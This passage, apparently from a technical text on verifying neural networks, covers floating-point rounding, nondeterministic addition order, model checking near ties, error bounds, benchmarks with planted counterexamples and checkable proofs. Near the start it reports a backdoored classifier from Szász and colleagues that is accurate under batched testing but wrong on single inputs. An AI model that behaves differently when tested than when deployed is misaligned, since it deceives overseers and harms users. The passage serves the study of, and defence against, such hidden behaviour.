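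A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, which add their shares at the same time. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on timing and can change between runs. Even when the order is fixed for a given computation, the library may divide the work differently when the program processes several inputs as a batch.

The table shows this for the easiest backdoor from Szász and colleagues. It lists the classifier's accuracy in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, when it processes images one at a time or in batches of ten.

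| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In PyTorch on a GPU, the classifier would appear normal to a tester who used batches of ten but give wrong answers to a user who submitted the same images one at a time, even though the weights were identical.

An ordinary network has no such switch, but its scores can still change slightly, which matters when two scores are nearly equal. According to Szász and colleagues, Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed in 2025 that reordering the operations can be enough to make an input adversarial.

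Enumeration usually relies on large batches for speed, as it did in the aircraft network timings. An aircraft would evaluate one situation at a time on different hardware. The final check should therefore run on the aircraft's processor, with the same library and a batch size of one. Even at 1,000 inputs per second, checking all 860,672 grid points would take about 14 minutes.

If the order of arithmetic operations varies from run to run, running each input once doesn't show what the program would decide under other orders. One solution is to use deterministic routines, which may be slower. Another is to record how far the best score exceeds the second best for every input. If rounding can change each score by at most e and this margin is always greater than 2e, every order produces the same decision.

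### Model checking and near-ties

A model checker proves a property of its model, and rounding can make that model differ from the program. Suppose the network for the robot in the corridor gives almost equal scores to "left" and "right" at position 1. Rounding differences could make it choose left on one machine, so that the robot moves between 0 and 1 forever, and right on another, so that the robot reaches its goal. A model checker that takes the network's actions from a stored table would prove the result for the machine that produced the table.

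The cautious solution is to include both moves in the model whenever their scores are too close to tell which is higher. The proof then covers both machines, but the model has more transitions, and the checker may report a failure that neither machine would produce on its own. In this example, it would reject the claim that the robot eventually reaches its goal.

A software model checker that works from the source code uses a more detailed model, but that model can still differ from the program if a compiler rearranges the arithmetic or the code calls a library whose order of addition the model does not include.

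### Making a proof cover the program

If a deterministic program adds numbers in a known order, bound propagation can follow the same order and round outward at the program's precision. Szász and colleagues regard this as practically sound. But the verifier then needs every detail of the implementation, and the proof may no longer hold after someone updates a library or replaces the processor. Some developers therefore limit their claims. PyRAT's team, for example, claims floating-point soundness only for analyses on a CPU.

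When the order is unknown, a standard result from numerical analysis gives a cruder bound. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about

n·u·S,

where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision or 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. This holds for every order of addition. If a neuron adds 50 products whose absolute values total 10, the error in single precision is at most about 0.00003. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount.

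For the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, the formula gives an error of up to about 8, so the widened range includes the output 0, which the verifier could otherwise leave out. However, errors accumulate over many layers, and the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. The formula also does not cover Winograd convolution, which computes different intermediate values instead of just reordering a sum.

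Exact arithmetic in the verifier solves only part of the problem. A solver that works with fractions makes no rounding errors, but the bounds it receives from the verifier would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic, and they doubted that exact solvers would be fast enough for neural networks.

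A solver can also represent each floating-point operation by its exact effect on the bits. The formula then describes the deployed program, provided both add numbers in the same order. In 2020, SMT-based network verifiers avoided this encoding because it was too slow. Integer-only networks are easier to encode, and the order of addition does not affect integer sums unless they exceed the permitted range.

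Another option is to change the network so that rounding can remove small errors. Jia and Rinard suggest making every value that enters a layer a multiple of a step s0 and every weight a multiple of a step s1. The exact sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the computed sum is off by less than half of s0·s1, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. For example, if both steps are 1/16, the sums are multiples of 1/256, and rounding removes any error below about 0.002. The method requires developers to train networks that work well with such coarse values.

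### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A verifier can contain ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, to reveal false proofs even when no other tool refutes them.

The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks with about 1.7 million parameters. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, so the planted ones were well hidden. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, N2V 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Five tools each proved 14 properties.

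NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark. The developers of α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, and their tool received its only main-track penalty on it. The published results do not show whether the cause was a false proof or a faulty counterexample.

The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas serve the same purpose, because their designer knew which 50 of the 100 formulas have a solution. CORA's one penalty and all 14 of SuperSimple's came from this benchmark. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) takes the opposite approach to SoundnessBench by using problems where robustness is certain, so any counterexample a verifier reports must be wrong.

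Dijkstra's warning applies to these tests too, so a perfect score leaves open how a verifier will behave on the next network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Like a standard SAT solver, a network verifier can output a proof that a small, separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof is the tree of splits and a short calculation for each leaf.

Take the property y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron example, and the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive, so that y = h2. The proof lists three inequalities:

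- h2 ≤ x1/2 − x2/2 + 1, from the relaxation of neuron 2;
- x1 ≤ 1, from the input region;
- −x2 ≤ 1, also from the input region.

It also gives their multipliers, which are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The checker multiplies and adds, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, and the result is h2 ≤ 2. If a rounding error had made the verifier write a wrong multiplier, the sum would not give the claimed bound and the checker would reject the leaf.

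The checker also has to confirm that the splits cover every case and that each relaxation is valid. Here this means confirming that z2 lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network, each layer's relaxation depends on bounds from earlier layers, so the proof must also justify those bounds.

The checker solves no optimisation problems and makes no choices, so its code can be short and computing with exact fractions is practical. But it has to visit every leaf. A search with a million leaves and a thousand multipliers per leaf would produce a proof containing a billion numbers, which takes eight gigabytes at eight bytes each. Writing the proof also takes time, and a verifier designed for speed on a graphics processor may not keep all the information the proof needs.

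Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2022. Two more methods followed in 2025, one by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer and one by Elboher and colleagues that uses a simplified version of the network. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, a tool can report that a property holds without supplying evidence.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but the theorem still assumes real-number arithmetic. Applying it to the program requires showing that the program's rounding error is smaller than the margin in the proof. In the example, all three leaves give y ≤ 2, so the program satisfies y ≤ 2.5 if its rounding error is below 0.5.
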